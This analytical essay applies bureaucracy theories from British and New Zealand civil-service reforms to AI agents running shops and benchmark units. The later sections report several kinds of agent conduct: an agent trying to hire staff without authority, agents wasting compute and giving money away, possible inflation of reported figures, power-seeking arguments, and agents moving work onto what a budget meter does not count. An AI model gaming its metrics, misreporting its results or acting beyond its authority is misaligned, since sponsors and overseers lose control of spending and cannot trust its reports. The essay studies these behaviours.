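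The Prison Service did not stay at a distance from ministers. Hogwood and colleagues report that its head had 43 meetings with the home secretary, while the heads of many other agencies never met their minister. In the four months from October 1994, the Prison Service and the Home Office exchanged more than 1,000 pieces of correspondence. Derek Lewis, the service's director, who had come from outside the civil service, lost his job in 1995 after a public quarrel over who was responsible for the service's failures. He said that ministers had examined its operational decisions very closely. Moving a function to an agency relieves headquarters of it only when Parliament and the newspapers take little interest in it, which is true of vehicle inspection but not of prisons.

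### Actions or interviews?

Keith Dowding and Oliver James defended the theory in *Analysing Bureau-Shaping Models* (2004), and Marsh and his colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. Dowding and James objected first to the interviews. They argued that officials may lie about their motives, remember selectively or say what they think the interviewer wants to hear, so their actions are better evidence of what they want.

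James had argued in his book that officials gave up nothing by praising the agencies, whereas taking one job meant giving up another. If those who designed the agencies praised them and then avoided working in them, their career choices would therefore be better evidence of their preferences than their praise. As an example of such praise, he cited senior people in the Cabinet Office who called Next Steps a success when they were responsible for carrying it out.

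In this dispute, the bias could be toward crediting politicians with the reform. British civil servants are supposed to do what ministers decide, so a retired official has some reason to remember the reform as the politicians' idea. Politicians have reason to agree, because they like to take credit for reforms. Marsh and colleagues found that the interviews matched ministers' memoirs, but the two sources are not fully independent, because both groups had reasons to tell the same story.

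Actions can also mislead researchers about what officials want. Marsh, Richards and Smith (2004), in *Understanding and Explaining Civil Service Reform*, reply that people often do things they do not want to do. The officials who helped turn the Prison Service into an agency are an example. James had made a similar point using the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which two people who each follow their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Actions are evidence of what people prefer only among the choices they thought they had, and to learn what those choices were, a researcher will usually have to ask them or read their papers.

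Dowding and James also argued that the reform should be compared with what would have happened without it, because ministers were demanding better management in any case. Suppose an official spent 50% of his time on policy before Next Steps and 30% after it, but would have had only 15% left for policy if the new demands had come without an agency. The agency then saved him 15 points of policy time, even though he remembers losing 20. On this argument, the finding that permanent secretaries manage more than they used to does not refute bureau-shaping.

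Marsh and colleagues call the argument unfalsifiable. That is true of a single department, where nobody can observe the missing 15%, but it is too strong for the program as a whole, because departments moved very different amounts of work into agencies over the same years. If Dowding and James are right, senior officials should have kept more of their policy time in departments that moved out more routine work than in similar departments that kept it. Testing this would require regular records of how officials spent their days. The recollections of 77 people, gathered up to ten years after the reform began, are a poor substitute. They do suggest that the top official in a small department always had more time for policy than the one at the Home Office, which such a test would have to allow for.

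In their reply, Marsh and colleagues also argue that bureau-shaping officials would have protected their core budgets, the money departments spend on running themselves, and accepted cuts to program budgets instead. But spending reviews in the 1990s cut the core budgets.

This is a fair objection to the simplest version of the theory. It is less decisive against the version in which officials want to shed routine work, because the core budget also shrinks when the clerks leave, as it did at the hypothetical ministry. Cuts would count against that version only if they fell on the policy staff who remained, and the lost posts at Trade and Industry suggest that some did. Marsh and colleagues add that after 1997 ministers turned increasingly to consultants and political advisers for ideas, which threatened the work that senior officials had supposedly reorganized their departments to keep.

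Dowding and James thought that any better theory should make correct predictions where bureau-shaping makes wrong ones. Marsh and colleagues answered that they were trying to explain one reform as fully as they could, not to predict anything. Their account is therefore hard to apply to another country or another kind of organization, though it may still be right about Britain.

### Predicting the form of a reform and explaining its cause

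In their reply, Marsh and colleagues accept that Dunleavy may have been right about the form of some of the changes but maintain that he was wrong about the cause. The two are easy to confuse because the same change can have different causes. A department might split off its services because its officials prefer policy work, because specialist managers may run services better, or because a prime minister wants to take services away from officials who will not change.

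Thatcher's files, which neither side had when they wrote, support the third explanation. Cooper and colleagues found no plan for agencies in her early years in office. The idea appeared after seven years in which, as she saw it, ministers and senior officials had blocked her efforts to make departments more businesslike. Her principal private secretary compared the proposals to Gorbachev's perestroika. Civil servants, ministers, trade unions and some of her own staff opposed them, which was one reason the report stayed secret for almost a year. The Treasury feared that it would lose control of spending. This resistance is hard to reconcile with Dunleavy's picture of senior officials who largely welcomed the change.

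Senior officials took part in the decision. *Improving Management in Government*, a note by the Head of the Home Civil Service, records that a meeting with Thatcher on 22 October 1987 agreed to commit the government "wholeheartedly" to Next Steps. The meeting chose the first option in a paper by Sir Robert Armstrong, who then held that post, and asked for more work to address the concerns raised. Drafting options for politicians to choose from is an ordinary part of a senior official's job. Armstrong's paper would support James only if it left out an option that ministers might have liked and officials would not.

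The files also fit part of James's argument better than Cooper and colleagues' conclusion might suggest. Much of what the officials had resisted for seven years was being turned into managers. Next Steps gave up on that and brought in chief executives to manage instead. The officials' dislike of management could thus have shaped the reform without any of them asking for it, because Thatcher had to find a way around them.

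The evidence that politicians forced the change is strong, since the interviews and files both support it and James accepts it. There is also reasonable evidence that officials' reluctance to manage helps explain why the change took the form of agencies. The claim that officials chose agencies so that they could do more policy work has much weaker support. It rests mainly on where senior officials worked after the split, and the Home Office is a clear counterexample.

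James's version makes a testable prediction. He expected agencies to last as long as ministers cared about how services were managed, and thought senior officials might take the routine work back if ministers lost interest. British ministries have taken back a number of functions since 2010, which gives researchers another chance to find out who wanted them back.

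## Later tests in New Zealand, local government and Britain

In the late 1990s, one reform affected two New Zealand departments at once, Social Welfare and Labour. Both sets of officials dealt with the same ministers, so a researcher could see whether they wanted the same thing. Shaw compared the departments using their annual reports and 22 interviews with ministers, chief executives and senior officials.

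### Two departments and one reform

In December 1996 a new coalition government agreed to replace New Zealand's unemployment benefit with a Community Wage, which people would receive in return for community work or training. It also planned to merge the Income Support Service, which paid benefits and was part of the Department of Social Welfare, with the New Zealand Employment Service, which was part of the Department of Labour. The coalition agreement left the details of the merger open, so the two departments could argue over them.

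Social Welfare's senior managers had openly wanted to get rid of their delivery work for years. In 1992 they had put each service into a separate business unit, a kind of internal reorganization that Dunleavy thought could prepare the way for hiving-off. They now argued for a full merger outside the department. They also advised ministers to apply the Community Wage to everyone of working age on a benefit, not only the long-term unemployed. This raised the number of people covered from 82,672 to 354,234 and strengthened the case for joining the two services. Ministers accepted both proposals.

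Labour's officials opposed the merger throughout. They believed that people who advise on employment policy need to work close to those who deliver it, and that their policy staff would lose good information if the Employment Service left. They also warned that such a broad Community Wage would be hard to administer. They lost, and in October 1998 both services moved to a new Department of Work and Income. A year later Social Welfare gave up child protection and community funding as well, and what remained became the Ministry of Social Policy.

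| | Social Welfare | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| What senior officials wanted | To shed delivery work | To keep the Employment Service |
| Staff before the reform | 5,980 | 2,196 |
| Staff afterward | Fewer than 200 | 843 |
| Core share of program budget before | Small | A third |
| Core share of program budget afterward | Nearly all | Just under a quarter |

Social Welfare ended up in almost exactly the position that senior officials want, according to Dunleavy's theory. But at Labour, 1,294 people left and the salary bill fell sharply, so anyone who saw only its accounts might think its officials had wanted the change too.

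Shaw counts the fall in Labour's core share against bureau-shaping, but successful bureau-shaping can also lower the core share, as it did when the hypothetical ministry became a control agency. Suppose a department spends 100 on itself and 200 on services from other organizations. If its own spending falls by 40 and its purchases by only 10, its core share drops from a third to 24%. The evidence against bureau-shaping at Labour is that its officials fought the change. The work of the remaining staff is also relevant, since only 52 of the 843 worked in the policy unit and the rest dealt with matters such as immigration and workplace safety.

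Labour's officials may have liked policy work as much as their colleagues at Social Welfare did, but thought they would do it worse without the Employment Service. They had some reason to worry, since Britain's Benefits Agency had caused its headquarters this kind of trouble. This explanation is consistent with Dunleavy's assumption about what officials enjoy, but not with his prediction that they will want to shed delivery.

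Niskanen's theory could also explain Labour's resistance, because a budget maximizer would defend a service that employed more than half his staff. Shaw attributes the resistance to a fear of losing information. His view of officials' motives draws on the interviews, but he does not quote them, so readers cannot judge how much Labour was also defending its size.

Social Welfare's senior officials conceded that they would probably not have got their way without the coalition agreement. The agreement included the merger because New Zealand First, one of the two governing parties, had insisted on it, while senior ministers in the other party were wary. Both departments wanted the merged service to be a Crown entity, a public body with more operational independence, but ministers made it a government department.

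In April 2001 a new government announced that the Ministry of Social Policy, a small ministry then 18 months old, would merge with the Department of Work and Income. The merger put policy and benefits back together. The prime minister consulted the State Services Commissioner, but freedom of information requests produced no evidence that ministers had asked other officials for advice.

### What local officials like doing

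Shaw also reports that Albin (1992), in *Bureau-shaping and contracting out*, found signs of bureau-shaping in Australian metropolitan councils. When councils put services out to tender, senior managers used the process to cut manual workers and hire more supervisors and professionals.

Dunleavy would expect this pattern, but it also has a more ordinary explanation. A council that hires a contractor to collect its rubbish no longer needs its own collectors, but it does need someone to write the contract and check the work. The mix of staff would change in the same direction whether or not managers liked the result. The evidence for bureau-shaping would be more convincing if managers had contracted out tedious services and kept interesting ones, even though contracting out either would have saved the same amount.

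In *What Do Bureaucrats Like Doing?*, Gains and John (2010) surveyed English local government officials about their attitudes and behavior. They found that officials with different interests and motivations sort themselves into different types of job. Such sorting could explain why the British civil servants whom Marsh and his colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether policy work was better than management.

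Officials who can move into jobs they like also have less need to reshape their bureaus. Dunleavy expected officials to look for a better post before they tried to change their agency. If someone who likes running services can become the head of a housing department, and someone who likes policy can work for the council's leader, neither has much reason to reorganize. A delivery agency may then end up with senior managers who enjoy delivery and would fight to keep it. However, researchers cannot easily tell from a survey how many officials chose a job to suit their tastes and how many came to like the job they had.

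Officials may also support a reform that appears to weaken them. In *When Do Bureaucrats Prefer Strong Political Principals?*, Gains, John and Stoker (2008) examined a change to English local government that was meant to give leading local politicians more influence. Officials were its most enthusiastic supporters. This is odd if officials want a passive sponsor, as they do in Niskanen's theory. In Dunleavy's theory, however, officials like to work close to political power, and a leader who can make decisions is more worth advising than one who can't. Gains, John and Stoker found some support for bureau-shaping. They also considered a theory by the political scientists John Huber and Charles Shipan, in which the freedom politicians allow officials depends on how much the two disagree about policy. Under that theory, officials who agree with their leaders have less to fear from making them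 stronger.

Choice experiments are a more controlled way to find out what officials value. EconPol's *What Are the Priorities of Bureaucrats?* describes one in which researchers put hypothetical choices to more than 900 procurement officials in Finland and Germany. The officials had few career or pay incentives but a lot of discretion, and their decisions depended largely on intrinsic motivation. They saw overly rigid regulation as the biggest threat to their work. These findings support Dunleavy's view that officials care about more than money, but the study does not test whether these officials would rather advise ministers than award contracts.

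Direct quantitative tests of bureau-shaping remain rare, but the same method could provide one. Researchers could ask senior officials to choose between a large department that left them 20% of their time for policy and a small one that left them 60%, then vary those percentages, the salary and the budget.

### Britain takes functions back

British governments have spent much of the period since 2010 closing public bodies that operated at some distance from ministers. The number of these bodies has fallen by more than half, according to *Why abolishing public bodies often goes wrong*, by the Institute for Government, a think tank. Some closures return work to a ministry, as does the abolition of NHS England, which was the largest public body in the country. In other cases, ministers merge two bodies or end the work altogether.

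Ministers set up NHS England in 2013 to distance themselves somewhat from the day-to-day running of the health service, according to the Institute for Government. NHS England planned, funded and oversaw the service, and the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) supervised NHS England. It resembled the Next Steps agencies, but it was a separate legal entity, and Parliament has to pass a law to abolish it.

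On 13 March 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that the government would abolish NHS England. A few weeks earlier his health secretary, Wes Streeting, had repeated that he would not do so. *One year on* (Hoddinott, 2026) quotes Streeting as saying that he could spend a great deal of time and taxpayers' money changing job titles and email addresses without helping patients. *DHSC sets out leadership plans for NHS England 'merger'* (Dunton, 2025) reports that Starmer could see no justification for "two layers of bureaucracy", or for leaving decisions about £200 billion of spending to a body outside the ministry. According to DHSC, the government planned to complete the merger by March 2027 and halve the combined staff by March 2028.

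Starmer also set the deadline. When a parliamentary committee asked to examine a draft of the legislation in advance, DHSC (2026) refused because "the Prime Minister's commitment" left too little time. The evidence that he drove the reform is therefore strong, but it does not show who first suggested the idea to him. In the Next Steps case, historians learned much about who first suggested the reform from Thatcher's files, decades later.

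James had thought senior officials might take routine work back if ministers lost interest in it, but here a prime minister took it back because he wanted more control. Queen Mary University of London's *A bonfire of the quangos?* argues that the ministers behind the 2012 reforms partly wanted to protect themselves from blame for the health service's failings. If so, their successors were not satisfied with that protection, much as home secretaries kept intervening in the running of prisons after the Prison Service became an agency.

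Dunleavy's theory implies that DHSC's senior officials should have disliked the plan. DHSC says the bill gives the health secretary new powers to manage several main functions of the health system through the restructured department. Its officials will therefore have more operational work to oversee. The move will also add little to the department's program budget, which already included the money it passed to NHS England.

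The prediction is uncertain because NHS England did more than clerical work. During the committee debate in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 1* (2026), the health minister Karin Smyth complained that having two centres caused duplication. According to figures from the same debate, an employee cost an average of about £94,000 a year in NHS England and £77,000 in the ministry, including pensions and employer costs. Some of NHS England's more expensive staff presumably did analysis and planning of the kind that Dunleavy's officials enjoy, so a policy official at the ministry could have seen the merger as a burden or as a chance to take over a rival's best work.

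### Did officials resist?

The public evidence shows more distress than resistance. Hoddinott reports that one senior civil servant described the process as "utter chaos". Staff engagement fell further at DHSC between 2024 and 2025 than in any other Whitehall department. The BDA, which represents dentists, understood that NHS England had received more than 4,100 applications for voluntary redundancy. Unions objected to the speed and scale of the job cuts, and Helga Pile of Unison complained in Personnel Today that the number of redundancies sought at NHS England had trebled within weeks.

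Meanwhile, senior officials carried out the plan, setting up a joint executive team and drawing up a timetable. According to the King's Fund, a health think tank, the ministry's permanent secretary, Sam Jones, told a meeting that the aim was to keep the bill small, "a bonsai not a Christmas tree". Some officials may have argued against the merger in private, which would leave little public trace. But the clearest concession went to opponents outside the civil service. In October 2026 the government dropped its plan to abolish Healthwatch England, which speaks for patients, after MPs from across the political spectrum protested, as Patient Safety Learning's *Yvette Cooper drops plans to abolish Healthwatch after outcry* (2026) reports.

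The plan has outlasted the politicians who announced it. James Murray was health secretary by the bill's first full Commons debate on 1 June 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 2 contributions to the Health Bill 2026-27* (2026). By September, Andy Burnham was prime minister and Yvette Cooper was health secretary, and the Institute for Government's *Will Yvette Cooper and Andy Burnham still abolish NHS England?* (2026) asked whether they would go through with the plan. They continued with the bill, and the Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026), dated 26 October, addresses its committee stage in the House of Lords.

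The bill had not yet passed on 3 December, according to Lilley (2026) in *Say yes*, a critical newsletter for health managers. If it passes, most of NHS England's national functions and staff will move into the ministry on 1 April 2027. The permanent secretary and the NHS chief executive will share responsibility for finance and strategy, and Lilley writes that a row over who is in charge has gone on for weeks. Consultation on the new teams and roles will not start before the day of the move.

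Officials could still do some bureau-shaping at that stage. Lilley reports that NHS England's seven regional teams, which oversee how local services perform, will move to a temporary special health authority rather than the ministry. There may be good practical reasons for this, but a senior official who wanted to avoid operational work would have suggested the same thing. Researchers should watch whether the temporary authority becomes permanent and, if so, who asked for it.

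### When officials reshape, resist or comply

Officials have the best chance of reshaping their agency when ministers have decided that something must change but not exactly what. Social Welfare's managers had a vague coalition promise to work from, and they had already organized their services into units they could hand over. They also believed they could do without those services. If they had depended on the benefits offices for information, as Labour's policy staff depended on the Employment Service, they might have joined Labour in opposing the merger.

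Officials are most likely to resist when they need the work they are about to lose or think it central to their department, as the Home Office did with prisons. In both cases ministers overruled them. Officials who argue with a minister give him information but leave the decision to him, so they succeed only if he is convinced or does not care much about the reform.

Officials who dislike a reform have a harsher method, which is to make public services worse. In *Bureaucratic Resistance and Policy Inefficiency*, Heo and Wirsching (2025) analyze this with a mathematical model. A politician has to decide whether to enact a reform without knowing if it will work, and voters then judge it by the quality of services. Officials have most reason to resist when voters are undecided, because a drop in quality will change few minds if voters strongly favor or oppose the reform. Resistance also makes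 service quality a less reliable sign of whether the reform was a good idea, and a politician who expects resistance may abandon a worthwhile reform.

Staff at NHS England's headquarters would find this difficult because they work a long way from patients. If they did their jobs badly, voters would be slow to notice and slower still to connect it with the merger. Voters would notice much sooner if nurses or jobcentre staff did the same.

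Officials mostly comply when a prime minister has publicly committed to a reform and set a deadline for it. Opposing it openly could damage their careers and would be unlikely to succeed, and those who stay can still hope to influence the details. Officials had even less influence over New Zealand's merger in 2001, since ministers had apparently decided before asking them.

Services can suffer during a reorganization even when everyone complies with it. The King's Fund reports that a senior figure interviewed about Public Health England, which the government abolished in 2021, estimated that managing the closure took up 20% of senior staff time. Some of that work fell in the worst months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Voters and researchers who saw services decline during such a reorganization would have trouble telling whether the cause was sabotage or distraction.

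## Applying the three models to AI-run units

The officials in these theories all want something for themselves. An AI agent that runs a unit doesn't need a salary or time off. If it asks for more money or compute, the reason must be its instructions, its training, or the usefulness of those resources for whatever it is trying to do.

### Instructions and habits

Instructions are the easiest of these to check because they are written down. Before Luna's shop opened, Andon Labs and Anthropic had set up a smaller one in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude called Claudius. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes Claudius's instructions, which were to make profits and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. We therefore can't infer from Claudius's efforts to earn money what it would have pursued without those instructions.

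Training can leave a model with habits that work against its instructions, because behavior that developers rewarded can persist in a job where it does harm. Claudius sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss because Anthropic's employees talked it into it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the experiment's second phase, suggests that training to be helpful led the agents to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Better prompts later reduced the unwise discounts, so such habits aren't fixed.

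A habit could also affect how much compute an agent uses. If a developer rewards a model for correct answers and ignores the length of its reasoning, the model may keep reasoning at length when someone else is paying for the tokens.

Dunleavy's motive is the hardest of the three to apply to AI agents, but a scoring rule could make an agent act like a bureau-shaper even if it doesn't enjoy any kind of work. If a company scores a unit on the share of customer complaints it resolves, the unit will score higher by keeping the simple complaints and passing the difficult ones to someone else.

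### Resources as a means to almost any goal

An agent might also seek resources because they would help it with its task, even if neither its instructions nor its habits point to them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of π. It would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources, since more resources would let it calculate more digits. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. Niskanen relied on a modest version of this idea when he wrote that even officials who mainly wanted to do good would need larger budgets.

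By this argument, an AI-run unit is more likely to seek a larger discretionary budget than a larger total budget. Friedman's Abe had to spend nearly all his budget on paper for tax forms. An agent in Abe's position could not use that money for anything else, so it would have little reason to want more of it unless its goal was to produce tax forms. Resources it could redirect would be useful for many more goals.

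How much use an agent has for more money also depends on its task. An agent computing digits of π can always use more, but one that has fixed the one bug it was asked to fix has little further use for money. Asking for more also works against the agent if it makes the sponsor suspicious.

The main criticism of the argument is in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which examines the claim that AI agents will seek power and disempower humanity in the process. This claim requires a strong form of instrumental convergence. Power being useful for many goals isn't enough, because an agent may have no good way to get it, or may have other goals that count against taking it. Thorstad considers an informal defense, which starts from the possibility that an AI's goals differ from ours, and a set of mathematical theorems, chiefly by Alexander Turner and colleagues. He concludes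 that neither establishes the strong form.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds at least some truth in the argument but doubts that it predicts much, because we often cannot say which of an agent's options gives it more power until we know its final goals. If an AI-run unit had to choose between more compute and access to the company's bank account, for example, the compute would be worth more to a unit that searches for software bugs, and the bank account to one that buys stock for a shop. Tarsney thinks the argument predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An agent running a café has no such chance, so its instructions and habits are probably a better guide to what it will do.

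### Niskanen's reward structure for an AI

In Niskanen's 1975 model, an official's job determines what he personally gains from output and the discretionary budget, and his tastes determine how much he values the two kinds of gain, income and perquisites. An agent has neither, so the model becomes simpler. β measures how much the agent's score rises with output, and γ how much it rises with the discretionary budget. The score can influence the agent only if someone uses it in training, puts it in the instructions or relies on it to decide which agent to keep.

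Suppose a company uses an AI-run unit to search its software for bugs. Each search costs $1,500 in compute, and each bug found is worth $100 to the company. The first search finds 40 bugs, and the next five find 20, 8, 5, 2 and 1. As in Niskanen's model, the company does not know what the work costs and will grant the unit a budget equal to the full value of the bugs it promises to find.

| What the score counts | Searches | Bugs found | Grant | Spent on compute | Kept by the unit | Company's gain |
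|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found (γ = 0) | 5 | 75 | $7,500 | $7,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Money the unit keeps (β = 0) | 2 | 60 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | 0 |
| Value of the bugs minus money spent, with the rest returned | 2 | 60 | $3,000 or more | $3,000 | 0 | $3,000 |

A unit scored on bugs alone keeps searching until the grant can't cover another search, and its fifth search costs $1,500 and finds bugs worth $200. A unit that can keep unspent money stops at the right point but keeps half the grant. Charging the unit for what it spends removes both problems, because a wasteful search lowers its score and unspent money doesn't raise it.

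The charge has to be close to the true cost. If the company charged only $700 a search, the unit would run a third search, which costs $1,500 and finds bugs worth $800. If it charged $2,500, the unit would stop after the first search and miss 20 bugs worth finding. The company must also be able to count the bugs, or the unit could improve its score by reporting one bug as three. A charge on spending also gives the unit no reason to ask for a small grant, because a large reserve costs it nothing and protects it from running out. A company that wants its money for other things would have to charge for the reserve as well.

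### Which assumptions carry over?

Career advancement is the motive that most clearly does not apply to an AI agent. A surplus can help Niskanen's official win promotion, but an agent has no next post. An easy schedule also has no appeal, since agents do not get tired. An agent may still do less work than it should for other reasons.

In Dunleavy's model, senior officials stop asking for money when the next request takes more effort than it is worth to them, and those with the most influence already hold good posts. This limit on budget growth is much weaker for an AI agent, which has no fatigue or rank and can draft another request with little compute. If the agent's score rises with its budget, it has reason to keep asking until the sponsor refuses, as Niskanen's official does, unless the sponsor limits the number of requests or charges for them.

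The lump-sum grant carries over to AI-run units almost unchanged. Andon Labs gave another agent, Mona, $21,000 for a café and, as with Luna, let it decide how to spend the money.

Niskanen's assumption that officials know their costs and the sponsor doesn't holds only partly for AI-run units. The agent sees every detail of the work, while the sponsor sees mainly bills and results. But a sponsor can record everything an agent writes, which no legislature can do with its officials. Somebody still has to read the record, and as with the bridge council's audits, the reading soon costs more than it recovers. The agent may also be a poor judge of its own costs, whereas Niskanen's official knew what a bridge repair cost.

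### Simulated businesses

A unit can spend more than the minimum cost because its agent prefers to or because its agent is bad at the job. The sponsor loses the same money either way, but only a preference for spending more would support a theory about motives. Experiments with small businesses offer some evidence about which explanation is correct.

*Vending-Bench* (2025), an early simulation from Andon Labs, has an agent run a vending machine and scores it on its final net worth, the sum of its cash, the money still in the machine and the wholesale value of its unsold stock. The agent is thus scored on what it keeps, which corresponds to a high γ. But because unsold stock counts at the price the agent paid, the agent can fill its storeroom with things nobody wants without lowering its score, as long as it doesn't run out of cash.

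More compute does not always earn more money in the Vending-Bench simulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model did best at its high effort setting, not at the maximum, which allows the most reasoning. A unit that always demanded the maximum would have been asking for slack. But the testers chose the setting, so the result does not show what the model would have requested.

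*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a larger job, in which one agent manages 20 machines at five types of site for 180 simulated days. Four of the five AI agents tested earned less than a simple set of restocking rules. The agents' ranking also changed when Shi and colleagues divided each agent's returns by the cost of running it. A sponsor that looks only at profits could therefore pick the wrong agent, because part of the cost is billed separately.

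In Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues' *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents run the farmers, roasters and retailers in a coffee supply chain and trade with one another for 90 simulated days, each trying to maximize its own net income. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, with GPT-6 Astra close behind. Like Vending-Bench, *CoffeeBench* shows how well agents pursue a surplus they have been told to pursue. The paper also tests whether agents inflate their figures under pressure to meet performance targets, a common cause of accounting fraud in human firms. An agent that reports its own results could raise its score this way without doing more work.

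### Real shops

In Claudius's second phase, Anthropic put the agent under a chief executive, another agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away fell by half. The chief executive rejected more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which cost the shop even more per sale than discounts did. Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

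Like the executives in Williamson's general office, Cash, the supervisor, had no department of its own to defend. But it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, the manager it supervised, and had many of the same weaknesses. Independence from the division's interests isn't enough for effective supervision if the supervisor shares the manager's habits.

Most of the money the shop lost went to customers. An official who wanted a surplus would have spent that money on himself or on people who could protect him, but Claudius and Cash gave it to almost anyone who asked. When Wall Street Journal journalists tested a similar machine, they persuaded it to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco*. This behavior fits a habit of pleasing people much better than it fits any of the three models.

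One episode looks more like the preference for staff in Williamson's model. After an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius asked him to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed down when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. A manager who valued staff for their own sake would have had reason to want a guard before any theft, and to look for another way to hire one after the objection. The shop did expand to New York and London, but Anthropic made that decision in response to demand from its employees.

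Claudius and Cash also wasted compute at night, sometimes exchanging messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". This is slack, since the shop got nothing for the tokens. Nobody had told the agents to do it, and more forceful prompts eventually stopped it, so it was probably another habit from training.

Mona's café in Stockholm is a harder case because more of the waste consisted of ordinary purchases. Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, had instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 between its opening in mid-April 2026 and mid-May. Some of the spending was normal for opening a café, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a handful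 of employees.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Once an old order drops out of the window, Mona may repeat it. This could explain the gloves, but some mistakes had other causes. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches, which was a bad solution but not a result of forgetting.

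An official who liked full storerooms would consistently order too much. Mona bought too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Errors in both directions point to incompetence. Bloomberg Government's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna overstocked, but this is less informative because a human shopkeeper can also misjudge how many candles people will buy.

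Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November the café usually had fewer than 10 purchases a day, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost as much as the café took in or more. A café that small needs little management, and restocking rules like those in AutoVend would need hardly any compute. Andon Labs may still find the token bill worth paying because it wants to learn from the experiment, but another owner would regard most of it as slack.

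### Do agents spend what they are given?

Running a business mixes spending decisions with a manager's other work. Other experiments give an agent a fixed budget of tokens or actions and record how much it uses. A budget maximizer is judged on its output and not on how much it uses, so it should use every token or action that could improve the result.

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a question-answering agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average of 13.77 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.24 with a budget of 100. Its accuracy also barely changed. The agent left most of the larger budget unused because it followed the same routine whatever the budget and stopped once it had a plausible answer, even when further searching might have shown that the answer was wrong.

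*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) found both overspending and early stopping. Agents had to turn their own abilities into cheap artifacts that could do a job at scale, and they could declare the task complete at any time. In 21 of the 60 runs, the agent used up its budget before declaring the task complete. When the experimenters let such runs continue, some agents produced much better results. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by contrast, often declared the task complete too soon. In one run, it opened a data file and received only the first part, with a note on how to read the rest.

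The agent that stops early looks cheap to a sponsor who sees only the bill. Hugh-Jones's point about budget increases applies here. Extra money helps an agent that ran out before it could finish, but it does not help one that stopped with money left.

*R³-Bench* (2026) looked at how models divide a budget among several problems, which is closer to the work of a unit's head. In one version, the models answer a set of problems from a single allowance of tokens. In another, they use tools, and each action that helps to solve a problem reduces a shared budget by one. The model must name the problem it is working on and put it aside before starting another, so the researchers can see how much of the budget goes to easy, medium and hard problems. The models could see their budgets but struggled to divide them well. An AI-run unit with that weakness could run short on one task and use too much on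 another without preferring either.

### Can agents estimate their own costs?

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models and four kinds of task: a puzzle about pushing boxes, questions that required several searches, repairs to real software, and a simulated warehouse in which the agent manages money, time and storage space over 24 weeks. The agent first did the task with no budget limit. The researchers then replayed the run to the same model, pausing after each step to ask how many more resources it would need to finish. The model could give a range or say that success was impossible. Asking afterward kept the resources used for estimating separate from those used for the task.

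In all 20 combinations of model and task, estimates were too low more often than too high. A bureau that wanted a surplus would exaggerate what the work costs. But the models' budgets did not depend on these estimates, so the models had nothing to gain by exaggerating. Low estimates would not rule out budget maximization either, because officials who want approval for a large program have reason to make it look cheap until the sponsor has committed itself.

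The simplest explanation is that the models were too optimistic. Weaker models were more optimistic, and how well a model did a task was only loosely related to how well it estimated the task's cost. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, at 75.8%, but the true cost fell within its estimated range only 23.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded slightly less often, but the true cost fell within its range 36.5% of the time.

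Optimism also leads to overspending. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been spent. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run when the model first rated success as impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs. It would also have cut off some runs that would have succeeded, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

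That saving is a fair measure of one kind of slack, which we can explain without attributing a preference to the agent. A sponsor that learns the agent's estimates are too low might sensibly add a margin to every grant, but this could make the problem worse. An agent that had learned to use everything it received would turn the margin into slack, even though it never asked for a larger grant.

Training can improve these judgments. Qwen-7B, a small model, judged a task's feasibility correctly 25.5% of the time before training on examples and about 90% of the time afterward. Estimating the cost was harder. Even after further training with rewards, the true cost fell within the model's estimated range only 47% of the time.

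*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) presents a method intended to keep agents within a token budget. Under the instructions, every token the agent writes, whether in reasoning or in code, counts toward the budget, and after each step the agent learns how many it has left. Before each step, it must say how many tokens it will use and keep to that number. The budget works mainly as a cap, because the agent fails if it exceeds the limit but isn't penalized for each token it uses below it.

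The meter in this experiment also doesn't count task descriptions or replies from other software, just as R³-Bench doesn't count routine file operations. These choices are reasonable for a test, but a company that copied them would give its agents a reason to shift work to whatever it doesn't count. For example, an agent might request a huge file instead of writing a few lines of code to find the part it needs.

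### Access that nobody granted

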